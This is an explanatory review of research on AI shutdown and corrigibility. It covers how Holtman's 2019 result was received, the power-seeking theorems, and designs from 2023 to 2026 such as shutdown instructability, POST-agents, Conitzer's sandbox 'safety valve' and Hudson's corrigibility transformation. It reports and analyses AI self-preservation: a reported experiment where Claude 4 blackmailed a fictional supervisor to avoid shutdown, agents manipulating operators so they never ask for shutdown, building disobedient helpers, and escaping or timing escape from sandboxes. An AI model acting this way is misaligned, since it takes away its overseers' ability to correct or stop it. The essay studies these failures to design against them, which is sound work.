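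ShutdownMod measures only whether a model complies with a shutdown request, so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 tried to prevent its shutdown by blackmailing a fictional supervisor. The ShutdownMod trials also involved only goals given in the model's instructions, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns goals that an agent acquires in training. Biyani and colleagues proposed repeating their tests on models trained to have bad goals and on models asked to pursue goals of their own choosing. To test the theorem more closely, researchers could train many agents on different rewards in the same environment and count how many avoid shutdown in a situation they have never seen.

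## How much attention the work received, and why

Gavin's 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, an index of AI safety research under way at the time, pointed readers interested in corrigibility to "Holtman's neglected result". Holtman's 2019 paper seems to have had few readers in its first years, but the field as a whole was less neglected. Leading conferences accepted work on causal diagrams and power-seeking, and other researchers discussed it at length.

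### Publication and coverage

AAAI and NeurIPS are two of the main conferences in artificial intelligence. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues published their four incentive concepts at AAAI, and Turner and colleagues published their power-seeking theorems at NeurIPS. Turner and Tadepalli published a further paper at NeurIPS in 2022. In late 2020, Carey and Everitt had founded the Causal Incentives Working Group to study causal models of incentives, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. FHI, the Oxford institute where Carey worked, credited the group with four papers in major conferences and journals. The group had three papers at AAAI in 2022: one on path-specific objectives, one on the value of information with several decisions, and one on how fair data can lead to unfair predictions.

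The power-seeking theorems also reached people outside the conferences. Turner discussed them on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. Another podcast devoted an episode to the paper, *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, produced the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new papers for people in the field. Krakovna and Kramar later extended the theorems, and several philosophers wrote about which conclusions the theorems do and do not support.

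An annual review that helped donors compare safety organisations covered much of the formal work from 2019, including Turner's attainable utility preservation, the reward-tampering paper, two papers on causal diagrams and Cohen's sealed room. The reviewer called Turner's work and the reward-tampering paper excellent, but found Turner's result hard to understand and thought many of the remedies for reward tampering were standard ideas in the safety community.

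The review covered one organisation at a time, which favoured authors with colleagues at those organisations. Turner was a student in Oregon, but the reviewer placed his paper with the work of Russell's centre at Berkeley. The sealed-room paper appeared near the end, in a section on other research, for which the reviewer admitted having less time.

Riedel and Deibel (2020) acknowledged a similar bias in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They collected research on the safety of "transformative" AI and restricted most of their analysis to about 360 items from 17 organisations with a declared interest in the subject. They left out other papers because they had no systematic way of finding them. In their database, 19 of the 92 technical papers from 2019 and 32 of the 82 from 2020 came from outside the 17 organisations.

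The 17 listed organisations did not include the Australian National University or Oregon State, so papers from those universities counted only if one of the 17 had employed or funded an author. Holtman gave his city but no institution on the first page of the 2019 paper, so the main analysis would have excluded it.

Shutdown research was also split across different areas of alignment research. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues sorted alignment research into five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes these clusters, and it places assistance games, the approach behind the off-switch game, with practical work on agents and causal incentives with foundational theory. Someone who followed one cluster might easily miss shutdown research in the other.

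### Citations and staff

The 2021 version of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues has 50 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. For a rough comparison, ETO's *AI safety* gives average citation counts for safety articles published between 2019 and 2024: 27.5 for the Technical University of Munich, 53 for Georgia Tech and 84.4 for Berkeley. ETO defines safety broadly, and a few famous papers can raise an average a great deal, so 50 looks ordinary for the field.

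Riedel and Deibel warned that citation counts measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on self-driving cars, can dominate the rankings because they have a wider audience. Much of the debate about shutdown also took place in forum posts and comments, which Scopus doesn't cover. And a citation counts the same whether the citing author used a result, disputed it or merely listed it. Thorstad's critiques, for example, add to the count for the power-seeking theorems.

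Staff numbers give a better idea of the field's priorities. Gavin made these rough estimates of full-time researchers in 2023:

| Line of work | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' outputs, including training on human feedback | 1,000 |
| Reverse-engineering the computations inside models | 80 |
| OpenAI's project to build an automated alignment researcher | 30 |
| Causal incentives | 4–8 |
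| Formal models of power-seeking and corrigibility | 3 |

The count in the first row is roughly 100 times that of the last two rows combined. Safety research as a whole was growing quickly. Its share of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. Research on shutdown incentives could therefore grow and still become a smaller part of safety research.

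### The 2021 exchange over Holtman's paper

Holtman announced his 2019 paper in a forum post, *New paper*, with links to the text and the simulator. In 2021, he posted a survey of the different meanings of "corrigibility". He wrote there that newer designs provably met more of the 2015 requirements, and linked to his paper as an example. Yudkowsky, who had helped write those requirements, replied that he had not come across the paper before and had not yet looked at it. He said he would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract, and advised others not to take them at face value.

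Holtman was puzzled, because he did not think the claims were especially large. Turner agreed with Yudkowsky. The abstract describes a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", and Turner took this as a claim about how real systems would behave after deployment. With about half an hour available, he read some six pages and listed his objections. He later said he was explaining why the abstract made him hesitant to read the paper, not judging the whole paper, and suggested that a better abstract would help Holtman's hard work get proper attention.

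Holtman pointed out that the abstract limited the proof to "non-hostile universes". He said that by "works as intended" he meant only that the layer had the formal properties he had defined. He suspected that his critics wanted a mathematical guarantee of perfect safety in all circumstances, and so would be disappointed by any paper that stated conditions. Turner still thought the wording went well beyond a normal mathematical claim.

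The exchange shows that one of the people who posed the original problem had not come across a proposed solution more than a year after its release. It is poor evidence that experts had examined and rejected the solution, since one critic had not opened the paper and the other had read about a sixth of it.

### Difficult mathematics

Holtman later wrote that he couldn't fully blame the world for neglecting the 2019 paper, because it is full of dense mathematics. One reader looked for a short technical summary of the 35-page paper, found none, and spent an hour or two reconstructing the argument in simpler notation. After what they called a quick skim of the later sections, the reader concluded that the design failed. Holtman replied that they had misunderstood the purpose of one part of the design.

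Another critic had to spend tens of minutes tracing definitions to see the simple fact that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if its normal reward will last forever. The critic strongly expected the paper to contain mistakes but did not want to spend a day or two simplifying it to find them.

Other evidence suggests that difficulty doesn't explain why Holtman's work received little attention. A third reader praised his writing as concrete and clear. Holtman also wrote two more papers with easier mathematics, and said their neglect upset him more. The power-seeking theorems also require demanding mathematics, including visit distributions and permutations of reward functions, yet they attracted far more discussion.

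One difference is that anyone can repeat the claim that optimal policies tend to seek power, and argue about it, without reading the proof. The title *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* means little to someone who doesn't already know the 2015 requirements. This difference may have affected attention more than the difficulty of the proofs did, though citation counts can't separate the two effects.

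### A word with several meanings

Robert Miles suggested the word "corrigible" in 2014 for ideas that Yudkowsky and others had already discussed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took it to mean "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". The 2015 paper used it for a list of requirements for a shutdown button. Holtman assumed in 2019 that readers would think of that list, but by the end of the year he had found that people's understanding of the word was "all over the place". *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* also notes that people in AI alignment use the word in many different ways.

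Part of Turner's disagreement with Holtman came from how they used the word "corrigibility". Turner was interested in an agent that defers to people because it understands that its own motives may be flawed, and he did not know how anyone would begin to formalise that. Holtman had proved results about six specific properties. Turner recommended his own practice of writing POWER in capitals to distinguish the formal quantity from the everyday idea. Holtman thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing, and instead tried to avoid the word "corrigibility" in his later papers.

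Other researchers had used different terms from the start. Orseau and Armstrong wrote about interruptibility, and Holtman complained that their paper's title and presentation obscured its connection with corrigibility. Everitt and colleagues wrote about incentives. In 2023, Carey and Everitt called their variant of corrigibility "shutdown instructability". Someone who searched only for "corrigibility" would have missed a lot of relevant work.

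That may be why one overview of alignment research left the subject out. Its author included research agendas that they understood well enough to summarise and could link to at least one researcher and some concrete work. They did not think corrigibility met the second condition.

The confusion over terms helps explain why some readers misunderstood Holtman's paper, but it is a weaker explanation for why others never found it. Dropping the word from his later papers did not bring them many more readers, and may have made them harder to find for people interested in shutdown.

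### Doubts about the results

Some people thought the results would be of little use even if correct. One reader, less than halfway through Holtman's 2019 paper, said it would be a big deal if he had solved the mathematical problem that the 2015 authors had failed to solve, but thought the hard part of alignment was the complicated relationship between a training procedure and the model it produces. On that view, a good theoretical utility function is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a safe system. The same objection applies to much of the work on ideal agents and optimal policies.

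Turner became one of the harshest critics of his own earlier work. In his 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he wrote that he expected the post to harm readers' intuitions about alignment research unless they had first understood his later essay on reward.

Doubts about a result don't necessarily reduce the attention it gets. The power-seeking theorems attracted philosophical critiques, defences and follow-up proofs partly because people disagreed about their importance. Holtman's paper had few detailed critics in its first years, so later doubts can't explain why it got little attention at first.

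Holtman thought that people could always find a way to dismiss a design, because for any agent a critic can invent an environment in which the safety measure breaks and then conclude that the real problem is unsolved. He is right that every proof has conditions, but a counterexample is still a serious objection if its environment resembles one in which people would use the agent. Researchers in the field have doubts too. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, says the existing literature does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

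### Pessimism and the turn to experiments

Holtman also blamed a widespread belief that nobody knew how to build corrigible agents. He wrote that when he asked people why they believed this, they usually answered "because MIRI" and turned out to have only heard about MIRI's more technical papers. When one correspondent asked him why MIRI's supposed impossibility results were wrong, he replied that there were none, since the 2015 paper proved only that one approach did not work. MIRI does regard the problem as very hard. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which presents its case, describes corrigibility as an especially difficult goal to train into an AI, and one that gets harder as AIs get smarter. This reputation may have deterred some researchers, but citation counts would not show that. A later prize contest on corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation, run by AI Alignment Awards,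 still received 118 submissions.

The move to language models and experiments also drew people away from theory. Gavin wrote that the active lines of research had changed completely in five years, and that theory "used to be all we could do". By 2023, Gavin's index listed Turner under work that steers models by editing their internal activations, Hadfield-Menell under attempts to expose flaws in current models, and Leike under OpenAI's automated alignment researcher. Everitt, Carey, Hutter and Cohen were still listed under theory. This shift helps explain why few people took up the formal work after 2022. It is a weaker explanation for the reception of Holtman's paper between 2019 and 2021, when Turner was still proving theorems and getting them accepted at conferences.

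### Few authors and uneven backing

Few people could have built on any of these papers. Holtman once gave a correspondent a list of ten mathematically precise papers on corrigible agents. He warned that it was incomplete, though he had tried in 2019 to find every relevant paper. Seven of the ten were on indifference or interruption. Armstrong wrote or co-wrote three of those seven, Holtman wrote another three, and Langlois and Everitt wrote the last.

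MIRI, where most of the 2015 authors worked, meanwhile published almost nothing in 2018. That November, it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. According to the annual review for donors, hiding the best work could make the field look unproductive and put off new researchers. MIRI did not lack money, since its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019. Nobody outside MIRI could tell how much of its unpublished work, if any, concerned shutdown.

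Some lines of work had much more institutional support than others. The research on causal diagrams had DeepMind staff, a working group, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as a co-author. Turner had a supervisor at Oregon State and co-authors at Berkeley. Holtman funded his own research and had no institution to promote it. Institutional support fits the record better than the other explanations because Holtman lacked it, while authors who published equally difficult work in the same years had it and got more attention.

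It is hard to say how much the backing itself achieved, because institutions tend to hire people whose research already interests others, and co-authors may improve a paper as well as publicise it. Even with backing, the field stayed small, with an estimated four to eight people working on causal incentives. Max Harms, who has proposed training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, later told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility and that it needed experiments.

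By the time people were discussing "Holtman's neglected result", Holtman was helping to write the technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. He was pleased that readers had discovered the paper, but said he no longer had time to follow the debate.

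## What later shutdown proposals took from this work, 2023 to 2026

Most of the later proposals began from the five requirements of 2015, but they drew unevenly on the research that followed. By then a prize contest had publicised the problem of corrigibility, and philosophers had taken it up, several of them in a single volume of *Philosophical Studies*. The off-switch game and attainable utility preservation became parts of new designs, but some later authors knew indifference mainly through its failures in 2015 and did not mention the repairs.

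### Shutdown instructability

In 2023, Carey and Everitt used causal diagrams to define what a shutdown design should achieve. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. It might also ignore a request to stop, for example by opening a new chat window.

In their model, the agent makes a first decision, the human asks for shutdown or does not, and the agent makes a second decision. Shutdown is a separate event after that. An agent that has built helpers which ignore orders may decide to obey and still fail to shut down, because shutdown includes the helpers. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

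1. It is obedient. If the human asks for shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty, or P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would not normally make.
2. It ensures vigilance. The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on is worth less to them than shutting down.
3. It is cautious. Shutting down is worth at least 0 to the human on average, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

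Without the third condition, an agent could obey every shutdown request and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that nobody could risk making one.

Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown-instructable agent benefits the human on average. When shutting down is better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down has an average value of at least 0 for the human.

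Suppose the person is equally likely to enjoy the conversation, worth 1 to them, or dislike it, worth −1. A chatbot that obeys the person and does not manipulate them is worth 0.5. A second chatbot manipulates the person into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also shuts down exactly when it should, so it is also worth 0.5. Carey and Everitt call such an agent "shutdown aligned". But if the person came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would be worth −1 to them, and they would be better off with no chatbot.

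Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents would not obstruct people who changed their minds. The 2023 paper made this precise. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it would do at least as well as shutdown under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant, a guarantee that shutdown alignment does not provide.

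The same framework allowed a comparison of earlier designs:

| Design | What it can guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Obedience to requests that actually arise | Whatever the agent does first, it can still obey, and shutdown is never harmful |
| Causal indifference | Obedience to any request | Some obedient policy exists |
| CIRL | Shutdown when the human needs it | The agent knows the human's values and observations, and the human never asks needlessly |
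| Constrained optimisation | All three conditions | The agent can work out which policies meet the conditions |

The guarantees for both indifference designs also assume that the human will stay vigilant if the agent has no interest in influencing the request. The row for CIRL does not show the danger of manipulation. In one example, an agent manipulates a person in a way that scrambles their answers, then decodes them. If the agent is wrong about how the answers were scrambled, the person's average payoff is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent simply obeys without manipulating them.

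The last design in the table is new but circular. It maximises an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions, but vigilance and caution depend on what the human really values, and a designer who could specify those values would have little need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledged this and suggested approximations from earlier work, such as indifference methods to remove incentives to lie and attainable utility preservation to encourage caution. They also noted that their definition permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still prefer to leave it running.

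### Three theorems about preferences

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) returned to the agent's motives without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it. Most of the theorem's conditions are ordinary consistency rules, such as preferring a higher chance of the better outcome, but it also requires that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such.

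The second theorem shows how rarely an agent can avoid having such a preference. Suppose an agent finds facts, and can have a short or long life in which it finds from 0 to 5 of them. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long one with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one.

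The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid or cause shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer finding 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 6 on both days, and prefer 6 on both days to 7 today and 3 tomorrow. If it also prefers 6 facts on both days to 6 today followed by shutdown, it will accept 5 today to avoid the shutdown and find 8 tomorrow. If it prefers the shutdown, it will give up 7 facts today and settle for 6 in order to be shut down. If it is indifferent, it will favor both trades.

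These results generalise the 2015 finding that only one fixed value for shutdown leaves an agent with no reason to interfere. Thornley cited the off-switch game, safe interruptibility and the power-seeking theorems as earlier examples of using decision theory to design agents, but the proofs do not use them. Thornley saw some promise in Armstrong's indifference, because its changing correction violates one of the conditions of the results, but referred readers to the failures found in 2015. The paper's list of earlier shutdown papers omits Holtman's.

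Thorstad objected that the first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would prefer to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent could take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on risks a terrible outcome, or it could care about respecting the request itself. The first possibility relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so Carey's objection about faulty priors and reward functions applies to it too. The second violates the condition that the agent does not mind tampering. Thornley considered training agents to be averse to tampering, but doubted that anyone could verify that the aversion was strong and general enough.

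### Agents that ignore how long they run

Thornley's own 2025 proposal drops the assumption that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Someone may have no preference between becoming a teacher or a carpenter, and a slightly higher wage for carpenters might not change that. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent person would choose carpentry once it paid slightly more. Thornley proposed training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending at shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer a long life with many facts to an equally long one with few, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

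With some further conditions, such an agent never pays to change how long it is likely to run. Suppose it can allow a probable shutdown or spend some effort resisting it:

| Choice | Facts if shut down early | Facts if it keeps running | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 (90% chance) | 10 (10% chance) | 5.5 |
| Resist | 4 (10% chance) | 9 (90% chance) | 8.5 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting scores 8.5 and allowing it scores 5.5. A POST-agent compares the rows one column at a time and allows shutdown, because doing so is better in both columns.

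*Corrigibility Transformation* describes this as deciding as though one could not affect how long one will keep acting. Earlier researchers had reached much the same idea in different ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent plans as if an event will not happen, and path-specific objectives let an agent ignore its own influence on a delicate part of the world. Thornley reached the idea through incomplete preferences, which require neither calculated compensation nor a causal diagram.

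The new route also brings back an old problem, because the columns show what the agent expects given a life of a certain length, and this kind of conditioning led the 2015 agent to manage the news. In the earlier coin toss, worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, suppose that an agent shut down before the payout earns nothing. Without interference, a long life is worth 5 on average and a short one 0. If the agent builds a free mechanical arm that presses the button after tails, it has a long life only after heads, so a long life is worth 10 and a short one is still worth 0. The arm is better in one column and no worse in the other, so the POST-agent builds it and causes its own shutdown after tails. Thornley recognised that an agent might treat its survival as evidence about other things, but expected this to cause little resistance in practice. Taylor's version of indifference had avoided the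 problem by setting the button's position from outside instead of conditioning on it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* makes the related criticism that very unlikely events can dominate a POST-agent's choices. In the table, the 10% column counts in full even though the agent will probably never reach it.

Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in 2026. The agents moved through gridworlds where they could collect coins and press a button that extended the game. The reward discouraged them from repeatedly choosing games of the same length. They learned to choose each length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

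Thorstad argued that this second measure hides a high "safety tax", meaning performance given up for safety. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 2. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 2. The neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, yet it scores perfectly because it collects everything available at each length. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Thorstad compared the agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Thorstad noted that Cullen and colleagues knew their measure differed from everyday usefulness.

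Thornley's proposal contains a partial answer. The agent chooses randomly between lengths in small worlds where an action fixes how long the game will last. In a realistic setting, every action leaves some chance of every length, so the agent compares its options separately for each length and doesn't need to choose randomly. But a neutral agent still won't give up a minute's work for a much longer working life, even when its owner would want it to. If a breakdown counted as shutdown, for example, the agent would have no reason to spend time on its own maintenance.

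How much this matters depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is thin. His calculation also covers only POST-agents. Other designs have other drawbacks, such as Holtman's factory agent improving an assembly line it would never use again.

### Agents that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson dropped the requirement that an agent not seek its own shutdown. The idea of an agent that seeks shutdown goes back at least to the 2016 result on death, in which an agent with negative rewards ends itself as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls that agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of working. As Conitzer describes it, Goldstein and Robinson's proposal addresses this problem by controlling access to the shutdown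 button. People can offer the agent shutdown in exchange for completing a task, and they can set up access so that dangerous abilities would let the agent reach the button on its own.

The 2016 arithmetic shows the appeal of the exchange and its weakness. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9, so running forever is worth −10. If people will shut it down after five steps of useful work, working is worth about −4.1, so the agent has a reason to do the job. But if it could frighten people into pressing the button after two steps, that would be worth −1.9, so the agent would prefer to do that. The rule against causing a press, which Soares and colleagues included in 2015, was meant to prevent this.

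Conitzer developed the idea into a safety valve. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and it helps people if it can't. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between the program and the rest of the world. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a shutdown button just beyond it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits the site. For manipulation, they can have it open when the AI solves puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating the operators.

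The argument that this works requires four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between these two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose a system can escape at level 4 and becomes dangerous at level 7. A system at level 5 shuts itself down, which warns developers. If developers go straight from level 3 to level 8, they get no warning. Conitzer called the assumptions rather strong and was particularly worried about the fourth, because developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. The AI might also delay its escape while it prepared backup plans, or shut itself down years later, when people had come to depend on it.

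The main idea the design takes from the earlier research is the reversal of motive found in 2016. Conitzer cited the off-switch game, its critics and shutdown instructability as a different approach, which requires people to judge correctly when an AI should stop and then act on that judgement. The safety valve was meant to work without such judgement, but its fourth assumption still requires people to act.

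### Paying an agent to defer

The robot in the off-switch game waits for the human because it expects the human's decision to be informative. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewarded waiting directly. The setting is Garber and colleagues' version of the game, in which each side knows things the other does not, with messages from the assistant to the human. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

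1. It earns 1 for waiting for the human, and loses 1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. It loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. It earns 1 if everything it tells the human is true, and otherwise loses 1.
4. It loses up to 1 for its impact on the world, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that are unsure what state the world is in.
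5. It receives the value of the task.

The weights are far enough apart that the later parts cannot outweigh the first. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1. Acting without asking lowers the assistant's score on the first part by 200. It cannot raise the score on the second part, where waiting earns the maximum, and it can add at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 across the other three, so the assistant always waits.

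In Garber and colleagues' example about deleting files, always asking had a payoff of 1 and the best strategy had a payoff of 7/4. Nayebi's assistant always asks, but it can also truthfully tell the person which code it has. The person then runs the code only when it suits their operating system, and the payoff is (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. In this example, honest communication more than makes up for the value lost by requiring the assistant to ask.

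Nayebi proved that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting the human, and vice versa. To show that this assistant is beneficial, the paper assumes vigilance and caution and applies a theorem from Carey and Everitt. It criticises their framework for needing an explicit account of human utility, though vigilance and caution still refer to what the human values.

Nayebi extended the guarantees to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and to agents that learn the five parts imperfectly. For a single step, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the planner's shortfall plus four times the error in the learned utility. This error is measured at its largest across all situations, including those the agent never met in training. If a sign error of the kind Carey described affected the first part, it would reward the assistant for bypassing the human every time,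 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Nayebi accepted that the remaining difficulty is the ordinary machine learning problem of whether the training data cover enough cases. Five separate parts may still be easier to check than one combined reward.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game such as CIRL. Every act includes an instruction to shut down or not, and the robot may block the shutdown or cause it. The title refers to the uncertainty of the off-switch game, incomplete preferences like those of a POST-agent, and utilities in which no amount of one good can outweigh another. Nayebi's weights imitate this last effect.

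### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto wanted a method that would make almost any goal corrigible without making the agent less effective. *Corrigibility Transformation*, released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers any change that people make to an agent's goal through proper channels, with shutdown as a special case. The method has three steps:

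1. The agent gets an option to reject any update at no cost.
2. At every step, its reward is the long-run value that its action would have under the original goal if it rejected updates, whether or not it actually does. It cares about no later reward.
3. It also receives a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first costs 1, the bonus is 0.1, and a person intends to stop the task once they see it begin:

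| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore the stop request | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept the stop request | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and be ready to ignore requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and be ready to accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent ignores the request under its original goal, but under the transformed goal it does the task and accepts the request. Because the agent can reject updates without penalty, unplugging is pointless, and the bonus gives the agent a reason not to reject them.

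Hudson proved that, until an update arrives, the transformed agent performs as well on its original goal as an agent that could reject updates. The proof assumes that the world does not respond to which goal the agent has, and that preventing updates has no value in itself under the original goal. The mechanical arm does not help this agent, because the coin toss is still worth 5 if the agent would have ignored the press.

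An agent with the basic version could still build a helper machine that ignored the button. The extended version also lets the agent reject updates to its helpers, so an obedient helper loses no value in the calculation, and it adds a penalty for creating disobedient ones. This would reverse the choice of Holtman's agent, which preferred the disobedient petrol-car machine when it had only its correction. But the penalty requires a list of all the actions that create disobedient helpers, and Hudson acknowledged that creating one may be hard to define.

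Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. The first adapted the 2017 off-switch gridworld to include proper and improper shutdown tiles, and the agent was supposed to disable only the improper ones. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this. A standard agent, agents with a small or large bonus for being updated, and an agent forced to accept updates almost never did. In the second gridworld, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update that stopped it picking unripe fruit. A large bonus worked nearly as well as the transformation there, but agents trained with the bonus often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went to look for an update.

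### Whether earlier designs were already corrigible and competitive

Hudson wrote that the existing literature specified no goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. The paper discusses the original form of utility indifference and its failures in 2015, but does not cite Taylor, Armstrong and O'Rourke, or Holtman.

Hudson's paper defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if proper signals never changed its goal. Under their stated assumptions, Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 agent and Holtman's agent both appear to meet this definition, because each acts on its old goal until the goal changes, apart from the effect of Holtman's maintenance penalty. Neither design gives up much performance. Holtman's 2021 counterfactual planner fits the definition more closely, since it plans as if the button did nothing. Hudson's claim is therefore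 too strong as a statement about the literature, and part of the transformation is a rediscovery of earlier work.

An important advantage of the transformation over those designs is that it tolerates errors in reward estimates. Indifference requires balancing the agent's estimated reward for continuing against its estimated reward after the change, and an error in either estimate can give the agent a reason to seek or avoid the button. Hudson's method uses the same estimate whether the agent accepts or rejects an update, so the bonus favours accepting even if the estimate is wrong. The method therefore suits agents that learn from experience.

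An error or a real side benefit can still make unplugging the switch look useful. If unplugging raised the value of the task from 10 to 10.2, the transformed agent would unplug the switch, just as Holtman's agent disabled its button for 1% more cars. Hudson advised designers to make proper signals disadvantageous for the agent to disrupt, which was also Holtman's solution.

Neither the earlier designs nor the transformation is enough to meet Carey and Everitt's stricter definition. Hudson wrote that the transformation provides only obedience, and that vigilance and caution have to come from the agent's original goal. If that goal rewarded the agent for misleading its operator, the agent would continue to do so after the transformation. It would accept any correction, but the misled operator might not think to make one.
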